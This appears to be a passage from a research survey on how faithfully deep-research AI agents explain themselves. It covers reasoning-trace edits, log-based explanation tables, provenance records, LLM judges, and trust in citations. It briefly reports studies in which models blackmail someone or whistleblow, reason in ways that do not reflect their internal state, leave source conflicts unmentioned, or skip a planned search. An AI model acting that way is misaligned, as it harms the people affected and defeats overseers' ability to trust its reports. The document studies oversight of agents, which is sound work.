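Replacing a step in a model's reasoning can make the reasoning look less important than it is, because the new text often doesn't fit what the model was writing. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of altering the reasoning of models in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model had almost no effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Alternatives that the same model wrote at that point had much larger effects, and for some sentences they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing altogether.

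Some models can also recognise text that is not theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unrelated word, "bread", into a model's reply. When they asked about it, the model disowned the word as an accident. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this ability most clearly. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, models treated inserted reasoning as their own, though they attributed the same text to the user if it appeared in the user's message. Han and colleagues could not edit closed models' reasoning directly, so they supplied the flawed argument in conversation, and these models also often attributed it to the user.

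An answer may also survive an edit to the reasoning because the model had several sufficient reasons for it, just as it can survive the deletion of one of two passages that contain the same fact. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that removing the paragraphs in which models playing a game announced their decisions changed their moves in at most 2.1 per cent of turns. The models could presumably reach the same decisions again from the analysis above. The researchers also removed whole branches of that analysis, and concluded from the results that the reasoning did drive the choice. Yet removing the parts where the models looked many moves ahead, which a reader would probably have thought the most important, made little difference.

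The effect of an edit also depends on where in the reasoning it is made. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to give each possible answer at the end of each reasoning step. Models often settled on an answer in a single step, well before they stopped reasoning, and the remaining steps left its probability unchanged. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy. An edit after that point would probably not change the answer, even if earlier steps had produced it.

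In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b long before the text revealed it. They could do this earlier on easy recall questions than on hard ones. Their early-stopping method saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU but only 30 per cent on a set of hard science questions. Backtracking and sudden insights in the text mostly coincided with large changes in the model's internal state, so even a heavily padded trace can contain passages that reflect what the model was doing.

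Other edits make reasoning look more important than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene in a situation. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but partly because this disrupted the models' usual format. The paper therefore compared the shortened reasoning with neutral filler and found that the content still had a modest influence.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests that edit the text, and proposes interventions whose results can be predicted in advance. Suppose a model reasons that three boxes of four apples contain 12 apples. If a researcher changes the number of boxes to five and the model answers 20, it has used the altered number. If it answers 17, the edit may only have disrupted its reasoning. A test that counts any change in the answer would treat both results alike.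 *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the same principle to models that write a checklist, rubric or query before making a decision. It uses only edits that imply a specific new decision.

This is much harder to do for research questions. If someone reverses an agent's judgement that a trial was badly designed, there may be no single correct way for the agent's ten-page report to change.

### What is known about agents with tools

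Khanzadeh calls his GPT-4o system an agent, but his paper describes no tools or searches. Jia and Mu, Han and colleagues, and Hao and colleagues also tested models without search. Their results may not carry over to agents, because models can respond differently to the same information depending on how they receive it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), six models adopted a program's output 40.2 per cent of the time when it came from a tool, but only 1.8 per cent of the time when a user supplied it. The difference was small for search results (75.4 per cent from a tool and 77.4 per cent from a user), which is some reassurance that this problem is smaller for research agents.

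Agents that act through tools may not explain themselves at all. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave three open-weight models tasks in which their stored memory conflicted with their written procedures. In 887 of 1,383 runs, the model resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and in 98.8 per cent of those runs it wrote no text. Across all runs, the models mentioned the conflict in 5.1 per cent and stopped to ask in 5.9 per cent. One model, GPT-OSS, pointed out exceptions in 31 of the 79 runs where it wrote any text, but in only 11 of 53 after the researchers added an instruction on how to resolve conflicts. A user would usually not have known that two sources disagreed, even though these agents did not give false explanations like the one about Einstein.

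Some evidence suggests that written reasoning affects an agent's searches. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares an orchestrator with its written thinking switched on and off. In one case, thinking led it to search for confirmation of something it already believed, but without thinking it sent a neutral query and found the answer in a single search. In another, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and never searched for it. The paper presents these as examples of thinking doing harm, so they don't show how often reasoning has such effects. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of any one reasoning step, because it switches off all the thinking.

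*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes the closest experiment to a test on research agents. The researchers gave agents either the first one or two steps or nearly all of an earlier successful or failed run, including its tool calls and results, and let them continue from there. The inserted reasoning is far more natural than a handwritten sentence because an agent wrote it. But the inserted steps also include the evidence the earlier agent had found, so any effect could come from that evidence instead of the reasoning.

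No one appears to have published a test that changes one reasoning step in a deep-research agent, lets the agent search again and compares the reports. In the Hawaii run, a researcher could replace Linda Lingle's name in the agent's reasoning with another governor's and leave the search results unchanged. The agent would probably search for the wrong person next, but it might then reread its first results, notice the mistake and still answer "Republican". Comparing only the answers would suggest that the reasoning had no effect, although it had sent the agent to different pages. Comparing the queries as well would reveal the effect, provided the researcher had also repeated the unaltered run enough times to know how much the queries vary without the change.

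## Explanations rebuilt from the agent's log

An account based on the execution log needs only the log, while changing one step of a run and replaying it takes access to the agent and many repeated runs. But a log can be a quarter of a million tokens long, so someone has to make it readable. A language model that simply reads a log and describes it often gets the run wrong, so Vineis and colleagues have the model help fill in a table first and then write the account from the table.

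### Filling in the table

The method first converts every log to the same format, in which each entry is a user query, a tool input, a tool output, a reflection by the agent, an error or the final response. This separates what the agent wrote, including its search queries, from what the tools returned.

A language model then splits the user's question into requirements, the smallest parts that someone could check separately. Some requirements concern the answer's content and others its form, such as a specific date format.

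For each requirement at each step, the model decides whether the agent acts as if the requirement were settled. It infers this from the agent's next action. If an agent has been looking for a governor's name and now searches for Linda Lingle's party, it is treating the name as settled. The model also looks for evidence that settles the requirement, both in the agent's own text and in what the tools returned. The label for requirement $r$ at step $t$ is

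$$\gamma_t(r) = f\left(\beta_t(r),\ \epsilon^{\text{int}}_t(r),\ \epsilon^{\text{ext}}_t(r)\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is 1 if the agent acts as if the requirement were settled, $\epsilon^{\text{int}}$ is 1 if the agent's own text contains evidence for it, and $\epsilon^{\text{ext}}$ is 1 if a tool has returned evidence for it. Each is 0 otherwise.

Every 1, unlike a 0, needs a pointer to the log entry that justifies it. An ordinary program discards any proposed 1 whose pointer leads to no entry or to the wrong kind of entry, such as a search query offered as proof of what a web page contained. An optional check also requires the entry's content to entail the requirement. The program, not the language model, also assigns the labels and works out what changed from one step to the next.

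| Acts as if settled | Evidence in the agent's own text | Evidence from outside | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

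Vineis and colleagues treat the top four combinations as consistent behaviour and the bottom four as mismatches. A language model then uses the completed table, not the raw log, to write an explanation of each step and a short summary of the run. It is instructed not to add anything.

### Two short runs

Suppose an agent runs two searches for the Hawaii question and writes no reasoning. The first search returns a passage that identifies Linda Lingle as the sixth governor, and the second returns one that gives her party. Neither passage mentions bills on global warming. The agent then answers "Republican".

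| Requirement | After the first search | After the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the sixth governor | Externally grounded | Externally grounded |
| Confirm that the governor passed bills on global warming | Ungrounded | Ungrounded |
| Find the governor's party | Genuine gap | Externally grounded |

After the first search, the agent moves directly to Lingle's party. It has evidently accepted her as the politician in the question, although nothing in the log connects her with the bills. A reader of the finished account would learn that the agent never confirmed this part of the description.

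In the Search-R1 run about Louisa Goldman, the agent made the opposite mistake by overlooking her husband's name in its search results. For the requirement to identify the husband, the agent's behaviour and its own text both score 0 and the outside evidence scores 1, so the label is "missed external evidence". The husband's title, which the question asked for, really was still missing at that point.

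The agent then answered "partner", which was her son's position. If the biography mentions that position, a model might mistakenly accept the mention as outside evidence of the husband's title. The entailment check should reject that evidence, which would leave the answer ungrounded. But if the agent had written "her husband was a partner" before answering, the label would be "self grounded", and the table would show no mismatch.

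### How well the tables match the logs

The tests used 548 runs. Vineis and colleagues built two agents on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one that follows the ReAct pattern and one that plans, acts and reflects in a loop. Each answered 116 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and 100 from HotpotQA. The other 116 runs came from TRAIL, a public collection of agent logs, and covered the same GAIA questions.

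For comparison, the researchers asked Flash-Lite to fill in the whole table at once, without the separate steps and checks. A human annotator also built a reference table for each of 32 runs, working directly from the log. The score is the share of the annotator's entries that a generated table reproduces:

$$\text{NFI} = \frac{\sum_t \text{matched}(R_t^{\text{gen}}, R_t^{\text{human}})}{\sum_t |R_t^{\text{human}}|}$$

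NFI stands for "normalized faithfulness of the intermediate representation", where faithfulness means agreement with the log. $R_t$ is the set of requirements listed at step $t$.

| Agent | Runs | Full method | Flash-Lite filling in the table at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12 | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 12 | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 8 | 0.644 | 0.046 |

Flash-Lite completed 11 of the 12 tables for the ReAct agent, and 74 per cent of all the tables it filled in at once scored zero.

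The gap is large partly because the scoring is strict. An entry counts as wrong if it has the wrong status or label, misses a change since the previous step, or points to the wrong evidence. Suppose each entry has five details and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would score $0.6^5$, or about 0.08, because all five must be right. A model that got each detail right 98 per cent of the time would score about 0.90. The directly filled tables may therefore have got many of the details right.

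The human ratings of the written accounts support this reading. Raters at least partly agreed that 27 of the 31 accounts written from the directly filled tables reflected the log, even though those tables scored only 0.061 on average. These accounts mostly failed by leaving things out. Raters thought 48 per cent of them contained the essential information, compared with 94 per cent for the full method.

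Flash-Lite did worse when it wrote an account directly from the log, with no table. Raters found 73 per cent of these accounts reasonably complete but rejected 46 per cent as untrue to the log. They were satisfied overall with 31 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the full method. When another language model graded a larger set, it rated the full method's account higher overall in 206 of 416 comparisons, lower in one, and the same in the rest.

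Direct narration also produced no account for 99 of the 548 runs (18.1 per cent), even with up to 20 attempts each, whereas filling in the table at once failed for only 2.6 per cent. Some of direct narration's failures occurred because the longest logs exceeded what the researchers' free Gemini plan could process. The direct narrator also seems to have received the original logs, with all their metadata, while the other methods worked from the standard format. Giving it the standard format would show how many of its failures came from the untidy input.

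The full method did worst on TRAIL, whose logs contain mostly the agent's own reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools, so the method had less to work with. Length was not the reason, since the eight TRAIL runs in this comparison had ten steps or fewer. Eight runs are too few to be sure, but the method might give a similarly poor account of a research agent with a sparse log.

Vineis and colleagues also say that the method reliably finds unsupported claims and missed evidence. The score does not measure this separately, because it combines mismatches with all the other entries. If one entry in ten were a mismatch, a table with every mismatch wrong and every other entry right would still score 0.9. The researchers also did not test whether reading an account helps people decide when to distrust an answer, although they designed the accounts for ordinary users.

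### Other records of a run

The main standard for recording where data came from, the World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013), is older than deep-research agents. It describes any process in terms of entities, activities and agents. Web pages and reports are entities, and a search is an activity. An agent, in this standard, is any person, organisation or software that bears responsibility for what happened. Relations connect them, so a record can show that a search used a query and generated a list of results.

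PROV also has a relation for derivation, but what an activity produces does not necessarily derive from everything the activity used. A painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas, and people would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Derivation also requires some influence, and W3C does not specify how to establish it. In the two-search Hawaii run, the agent might have had 20 passages in its context when it wrote "Republican". A PROV record can list the answer as derived from one of them, but somebody has to find that out first, perhaps by deleting the passage and replaying the run.

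*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents that steer workflows, a case earlier extensions were not designed for. But none of PROV's seven core relations indicates whether a source supports or contradicts a claim, which is what a reader checking a report most needs to know.

A record also has to distinguish what caused an agent's actions from what supports its claims, since a false memory can lead the agent to act without supporting any claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, therefore propose two views of each run. One shows what the agent did and what influenced it, and the other shows which evidence supports or contradicts which claims. If text from a page contributed to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the page supports it, the second view contains only a "candidate" link. Neither view can replace the other, since very different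 runs can end with the same claims and the same supporting pages.

Rasheed and colleagues want the agent to build a provenance graph of its evidence while it writes. The graph records an excerpt and a time for each source, and each claim's location in the report. Reasoning steps, classified as deduction, induction or synthesis, connect the sources to the claims. Unlike PROV's core relations, the graph's links can show that one item supports, contradicts or is a prerequisite for another.

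The claim-level graph suits long reports better than the table of requirements does, because a reader could start from any sentence. A report may contain hundreds of claims that the user never asked for, and the table would cover only those that bear on a requirement. The graph is weaker on reasoning. Rasheed and colleagues complain that an agent's real inferences happen in activations that vanish after each word, but the reasoning steps that the model writes into the graph don't recover those inferences any more than other reasoning traces do. Rasheed and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to change stored steps and see what follows, which would at least make the reasoning testable.

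Raza and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet that contains more than any of these. Besides the plan, the tool records and the hashes, it includes the alternatives the agent rejected, any safeguards it triggered, its energy use, and timestamped signatures. Before the system releases its answer, a program checks the packet's signatures, compares its hashes with the log, measures how closely the run followed the plan, and looks for disparities between groups of people. If any check fails, the system withholds the answer and alerts a person.

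For a research agent, the comparison with the plan could be misleading. An agent that changes direction after a surprising result may be doing good research, but it would match its original plan less closely. The comparison would therefore depend on whether the packet records the original plan or the revised one.

Raza and colleagues illustrate the packet with a simple score for citations:

$$A_f = \frac{|D_{\text{cite}} \cap D_{\text{ret}}|}{\max(1, |D_{\text{cite}}|)}$$

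$D_{\text{cite}}$ is the set of documents the answer cites, and $D_{\text{ret}}$ is the set the agent retrieved. The score is the fraction of cited documents that the agent retrieved. An agent that retrieves ten documents and cites four of them scores 1. If it also cites a fifth that it never retrieved, it scores 0.8. The score is useful for catching invented references. Raza and colleagues call it a measure of faithfulness, but an agent could score 1 by citing retrieved documents that don't support its answer, or that it attached after answering from parametric memory.

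Elsewhere, the survey describes a better test, which is to remove a tool's output, replay the run and measure how far the outcome changes. *From Features to Actions* (2026) describes a version of the packet that can include such results. This version contains the explanation, the evidence behind it, and signs of how reliable the explanation is, including whether a replay is consistent with the original run.

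### What the labels leave open

Vineis and colleagues say that people need reliable explanations of "what an agent did and why". Their labels cover only what the agent did. An agent that could have named Lingle's party without searching, but searched anyway, gets the same label, "externally grounded", as one that learned her party from the passage. The label means that the log contained evidence when the agent acted, but the agent may not have used it.

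They answer this objection by saying that the method can explain only the behaviour and evidence in the log, and that they set out to do no more. That is fair, although words like "grounded" suggest a stronger claim. The table could also make tests of cause less work. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted every passage in turn, but someone with a completed table could start with the passages its pointers lead to.

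A more serious weakness is that the method counts an agent's own assertions as evidence. If an agent answers "Republican" with no source or reasoning, the answer is ungrounded. If it first writes "Lingle was a Republican", the same answer is self-grounded and the method classes the behaviour as consistent, even though the agent has no better basis for its answer. An agent that writes a lot will therefore tend to look better than a terse one. Even a search query can count, so "Linda Lingle Republican" might serve as internal evidence of her party.

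The separate columns partly fix the problem by showing which kind of evidence there was. Anyone checking a research report should treat "self grounded" as a warning that no source in the log settles the point.

Careful agents create the opposite problem. Suppose an agent finds Lingle's party on one page and looks for a second page to confirm it. Its next action suggests that the question is still open, although the first page has settled it, so the table may show "missed external evidence", the same label Search-R1 would get for overlooking the name of Goldman's husband. A reader who only counts mismatches could then mistake cross-checking, which is good practice, for carelessness.

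Both problems come partly from inferring the agent's position from its next action. An agent working on a question with five requirements may search for only one of them next, so the model has to guess the agent's position on the other four. The program can confirm that a pointer leads to the right kind of entry, but not that the model interpreted the action correctly. Readers can inspect every positive entry, and the tables from Vineis and colleagues' method mostly match those of human annotators. But the annotators also had to infer what the agent had settled from what it did next, so the match shows that people and the model read the log in a similar way, and both could be wrong about the agent.

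The negative entries are harder to check. "Ungrounded" means that the model found no evidence, so the entry has no passage to point to. If the model overlooks a relevant sentence on a long page, the table will wrongly list the agent's action as ungrounded. To be certain, a reader would have to search the whole log, which the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

In a team of agents, an orchestrator receives notes from other agents, and a log may well record these as tool outputs. The method would then count them as outside evidence, even though a language model wrote them. In AI-Q, more than two thirds of the sampled sentences in such notes were faulty, so the method could classify a claim as externally grounded when it is based on a note that no web page supports. To avoid this, the table would have to trace each note back to the original pages.

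### Who has the log

The company that runs an agent, or anyone who runs an open-source agent on their own equipment, can record everything this method needs. ChatGPT users don't get a detailed enough log. Developers who use OpenAI's API get the pages' URLs but not their text, so to fill in the column for outside evidence they would have to download the pages again and assume they hadn't changed.

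Researchers also have trouble getting logs. Vineis and colleagues found only one public collection of logs, TRAIL, for a question-answering test, and had to run their own agents to get logs with more varied tool use. They acknowledge that incomplete logging limits what anyone can reconstruct. Their method also depends on the agent's operator keeping a good log and agreeing to share it.

A user who does get a log has to trust that it is genuine. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent records and found that few reported any protection against tampering. The hashes and signatures in the Minimal Explanation Packet would reveal later changes to the log. But a company that both records the run and signs the packet could leave something out before signing, and the signature would still be valid.

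## How far the tests of explanations can be trusted

Most research on agents' explanations depends on LLM judges, because people can't read enough of the material. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, for example, say that paying people to make their 80,000 comparisons would have cost too much. Researchers usually have people grade a small sample and check whether the judge's grades match theirs. Even a judge that passes this check can distort a score, and an accurate score does not measure whether explanations help readers.

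### Agreement between judges and people

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and a person choose the same label. It can be high for the wrong reason. If 95 per cent of citations are sound, a judge that accepts every citation without reading it will agree with a careful person 95 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

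Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, two graduate students from a pool of four labelled each of the 50 sentences, choosing from six labels, and a third settled any disagreement. The kappa between the first two was 0.71. The automated method matched the settled labels 76 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The last two figures imply a chance agreement of about 37 per cent, since (0.76 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) is about 0.62.

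The method therefore seems to do almost as well as a person. But settled labels contain fewer mistakes than one student's labels and should be easier to match, so the true gap may be wider than the one between 0.71 and 0.62. The sample also has only 50 sentences, so the real rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 86 per cent. All 50 came from AI-Q, which makes them weaker evidence of the method's accuracy on the other two systems.

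Hirsch and colleagues also checked whether the method picks the right passages when it traces an error back to an earlier agent, and people agreed with its choices on 75 per cent of the relevant sentences. Errors attributed to the orchestrator don't need this tracing, but tracing an error back through two agents requires both steps to be right. If each step is right 75 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are right only 56 per cent of the time.

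Vineis and colleagues provide an example of high agreement that means very little. People and an LLM judge rated whether 63 written accounts matched the tables behind them. The people accepted 60, the judge accepted 62, and they agreed on 59, or 94 per cent. But the one account the judge rejected was not among the three that people rejected. Chance alone would produce

$$p_e = \frac{60}{63} \times \frac{62}{63} + \frac{3}{63} \times \frac{1}{63} \approx 0.94$$

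The reported weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, is −0.09. With only three rejections, neither this figure nor the 94 per cent proves whether the judge is good or bad.

It is more useful to look at the accounts that people rejected and ask how many the judge rejected too. For four other comparisons, each covering 86 accounts, the numbers were:

| Question | Rejected by people | Also rejected by the judge |
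|---|---|---|
| Is the account true to the log? | 16 | 14 |
| Does it contain the essential information? | 25 | 9 |
| Is it clearly written? | 16 | 7 |
| Is it satisfactory overall? | 33 | 11 |

The judge missed most of the incomplete and unsatisfactory accounts. It caught 14 of the 16 accounts that people had found untrue to the log, and Vineis and colleagues present this as support for using their tables in place of the log, since the judge saw only the table. But their other percentages imply that the judge also rejected about 20 of the 70 accounts that people had accepted.

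A lenient judge can understate the advantage of the method its users are promoting. People rated 22 per cent of 23 accounts written directly from the log, the competing method, as satisfactory overall, while the judge rated 83 per cent as satisfactory. On a four-point scale, people scored Vineis and colleagues' full method 1.35 points higher than direct narration, and the judge scored it 0.62 points higher on a larger set.

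*DeepTRACE* reports correlations between its judge and human labels instead of kappa. The correlation was 0.62 for source support and 0.72 for 100 ratings of how confident an answer sounded. The judge's error rate can't be worked out from a correlation alone. A correlation of 0.62 would mean that the judge was right 81 per cent of the time if half the statements were supported and it erred equally in both directions, but other mixtures of errors could give the same figure.

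Using correlation to compare the judge's confidence ratings with people's could hide a serious error. A judge that scored every answer one point higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them. But every one-sided answer that people scored 4 would get a 5, and *DeepTRACE* would count it as overconfident.

A judge that disagrees with people is not always wrong. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested Sauron, a tool that checks an agent's work against a list of criteria. On 2,586 criteria for personal-assistant tasks, Sauron disagreed with people 65 times. The researchers reviewed all 65 cases and concluded that 62 were disputes about how to read the criterion, not about the evidence. Often Sauron failed the agent over one clause of a criterion that people considered satisfied as a whole. The same problem arises when a source only partly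 supports a claim, and more accurate judges won't solve it unless researchers first decide what counts as support.

### How a judge's mistakes change a support rate

Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of the citations that really support their claims and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of those that don't. If $s$ is the true share of sound citations, the judge will report

$$m = 0.9s + 0.2(1 - s)$$

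| True support rate (%) | Reported support rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 48 |
| 80 | 76 |
| 97 | 88 |

This judge makes bad reports look better and good reports look worse, so a real 57-point gap between the best and worst reports shrinks to 40. It harms the best report most, rejecting about 12 of every 100 citations there, though about 10 of those 12 are sound. The strict judges that Goo and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake.

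Someone who knows the judge's two error rates can reverse the calculation:

$$s = \frac{m - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2}$$

Correcting for the judge's errors then turns a reported 76 per cent into the true 80 per cent. But researchers have to estimate the error rates from the same small human sample. If the judge really accepts 85 per cent of sound citations, the corrected figure is 86 per cent, and if it accepts 95 per cent, the corrected figure is 75 per cent. A sample of 100 citations is too small to distinguish reliably between these acceptance rates.

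The judge's mistakes won't change the ranking of systems if its error rates are the same for each one, but those rates may differ. For example, two agents might both have a true support rate of 80 per cent, though one stays close to its sources' wording and the other paraphrases freely. If the judge accepts 95 per cent of the first agent's sound citations, 85 per cent of the second's, and 20 per cent of the unsound citations from each, it will report support rates of 80 and 72 per cent. To rule this out, researchers would need people to check a sample of citations from each system, not one sample for the whole study.

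### Finding a mistake in a long log

Finding where a run went wrong is harder than checking whether a page supports a sentence, because the evidence may be anywhere in the log. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors in 148 logs, recording the type of each error and the step where it occurred. Most of the logs came from an open-source deep-research agent answering GAIA questions, and the rest from an agent repairing software. The average GAIA log was about 287,000 tokens long, and the longest was 7.5 million.

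Each model received a whole log and had to list its errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the type and the step for 18 per cent of errors in the GAIA logs and 5 per cent in the software logs. Three of the eight models couldn't process the software logs because the logs exceeded their context windows. Models generally did worse on longer logs.

About 42 per cent of the errors marked in TRAIL concerned formatting or instructions, such as printing too much text. These errors matter to developers but often not to readers who want to know whether a research answer is well founded, so TRAIL is only a rough guide to how well models find the mistakes those readers care about.

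Two teams tested newer models in 2026, each comparing a single reading of the whole log with its own tool for examining the log in smaller pieces. One was Sanayei and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI. The other, at the software company Deepchecks, was Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. These are their results on the GAIA logs, in per cent:

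| Team and model | Method | Right step | Right step and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madvil and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Whole log at once | 29.2 | 14.6 |
| | Step by step | 82.3 | 61.6 |
| Sanayei and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole log at once | 55 | 22 |
| | Targeted queries, with checks | 73 | 44 |

In each team's experiment, the same model did much better when it read less at a time. But the two teams' figures are not comparable. Both teams say they use TRAIL's measures, but Madvil and colleagues describe the share of reported errors that match an annotated one, while Sanayei and colleagues describe the share of annotated errors that the tool found. If a log contains ten errors and a tool correctly reports two of them and nothing else, the tool scores 100 per cent by the first definition and 20 per cent by the second.

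On the software logs, Sauron still got both the type and step right for only 10 per cent of the errors, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol reading each log all at once. Madvil and colleagues report 63.8 per cent on these logs by their own definition.

Some of the apparent failures may be faults in TRAIL's labels, so a judge that fully understood a run could still lose marks. Madvil and colleagues found a log in which the agent repeatedly called a tool with invalid input. The annotators attributed this to the tool at two steps and to the language model at two later ones. In another log, the model skipped its planned search and answered from parametric memory. The annotators recorded this under two types with almost the same definition, "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance".

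### A hit rate needs a false-alarm rate

A judge that flags many faulty runs may also flag many correct ones. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed this with a simulated support desk, where a program inserted one fault at a time into correct runs. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply still flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. It could not have detected the faults, because its input was identical for the faulty run and the correct one, and it flagged the correct runs at the same rate.

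Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting one rate from the other:

$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{same run without the fault})$$

This correction is the same as the control in the planted-phrase experiments, but applied to the judge instead of the agent. It gives exactly zero for the four hidden faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

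Sanayei and colleagues also used paired runs, matching each of 637 faulty runs from a personal assistant with a clean one. A judge that saw only the agent's response did worse than chance, flagging 51 per cent of the faulty runs and 68 per cent of the clean ones. With the full log, it flagged 84 per cent of the faulty runs and 13 per cent of the clean ones. Sauron, which also checked the final state of the user's files and accounts, flagged 97 and 2 per cent respectively. These faults were artificial, and Sauron's lower scores on TRAIL suggest that real ones are harder to find.

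Guessing can be a useful comparison. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 of TRAIL's logs and asked it which step contained the error. GPT-4o came within two steps in 18 per cent of the logs but never named the exact step. Always guessing the middle step would have been right in 10 per cent of the research logs and 3 per cent of the software logs.

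### What ratings and interventions leave out

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, human ratings measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the system reached its answer. If one agent takes a drug's maximum dose from a regulator's page and another recalls the dose and cites the page afterwards, their reports can be identical. Raters would then have no basis for scoring them differently, and hiring more or better raters would not help.

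An intervention could distinguish the two agents, but it wouldn't establish that the explanation is useful. An experimenter might find that 14 of the 60 pages an agent read affected its conclusion, and publish a complete and faithful list of them with a score for each. A doctor could read the whole list and still not notice that one page was ten years out of date. To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to test it on people and include some wrong answers in the test.

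| Kind of explanation | Suitable test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Compare each claim with the cited pages, using a judge checked against people | The pages support the claims | Whether the agent used those pages, and what it left out |
| Reasoning trace | Change a step, let the agent continue, and compare its searches and answer with repeats of the unaltered run | The step affected the run | Whether the reasoning is sound, and what the agent did not write down |
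| Account of what caused the answer | Change or remove a document and rerun the agent | The answer depended on that document | Whether the document is right, and whether others mattered too |
| Account of what the agent did | Compare the account with a complete log, including logs with planted faults | The account matches the log | Why the agent did it, and anything the log omits |
| Any of these, as help for readers | Give people right and wrong answers, with and without the explanation | People become better at telling right answers from wrong ones | Whether the explanation is faithful |

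### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment run in March 2024 with 303 people. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and some participants' citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

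People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, although random links earned less trust than relevant ones. Five citations did no better than one. The differences were small. From the published test statistic, $F(2, 3037) = 10.23$, the number of citations explains

$$\eta^2 = \frac{2 \times 10.23}{2 \times 10.23 + 3037} \approx 0.007$$

or about 0.7 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The test also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten of them, so it overstates how certain the result is.

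Even the relevant citations could not have been faithful, because the researchers' program found them by searching Google for the finished answer. Participants had no way to know this, and their trust still rose.

People checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8 per cent), though 42 per cent of the people who saw citations checked at least once. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address, so these figures don't show how many people would read the page. People who checked trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as distrustful people checking more, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered someone's trust.

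### Catching wrong answers

Trust is a mistake only when the answer is wrong, so a better experiment compares how people treat right and wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues at Princeton and Microsoft did this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources to verify details and took contradictions as a warning. The team then gave 308 people difficult questions with known answers, along with responses attributed to an invented model called Theta. The team had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each response was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

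An explanation here meant the supporting details a chatbot usually adds to its answer, whether or not they are faithful. These details made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to follow wrong ones.

Both additions made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions. They did rely less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that some of them read closely enough to notice. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this finding depends on few examples.

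Invented figures with the same pattern show why the distinction matters:

| What people see | Follow a right answer (%) | Follow a wrong answer (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| With an explanation | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| With sources | 75 | 30 | 45 |

The explanation adds ten points to both columns, so it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It can still lead to better decisions overall. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, people who see only the answer make the right choice in 68 per cent of cases, by following a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Adding either an explanation or sources raises this to 74 per cent. However, people follow half of the wrong answers when they have explanations and fewer than a third when they have sources, which would matter a great deal if a wrong answer could hurt someone.

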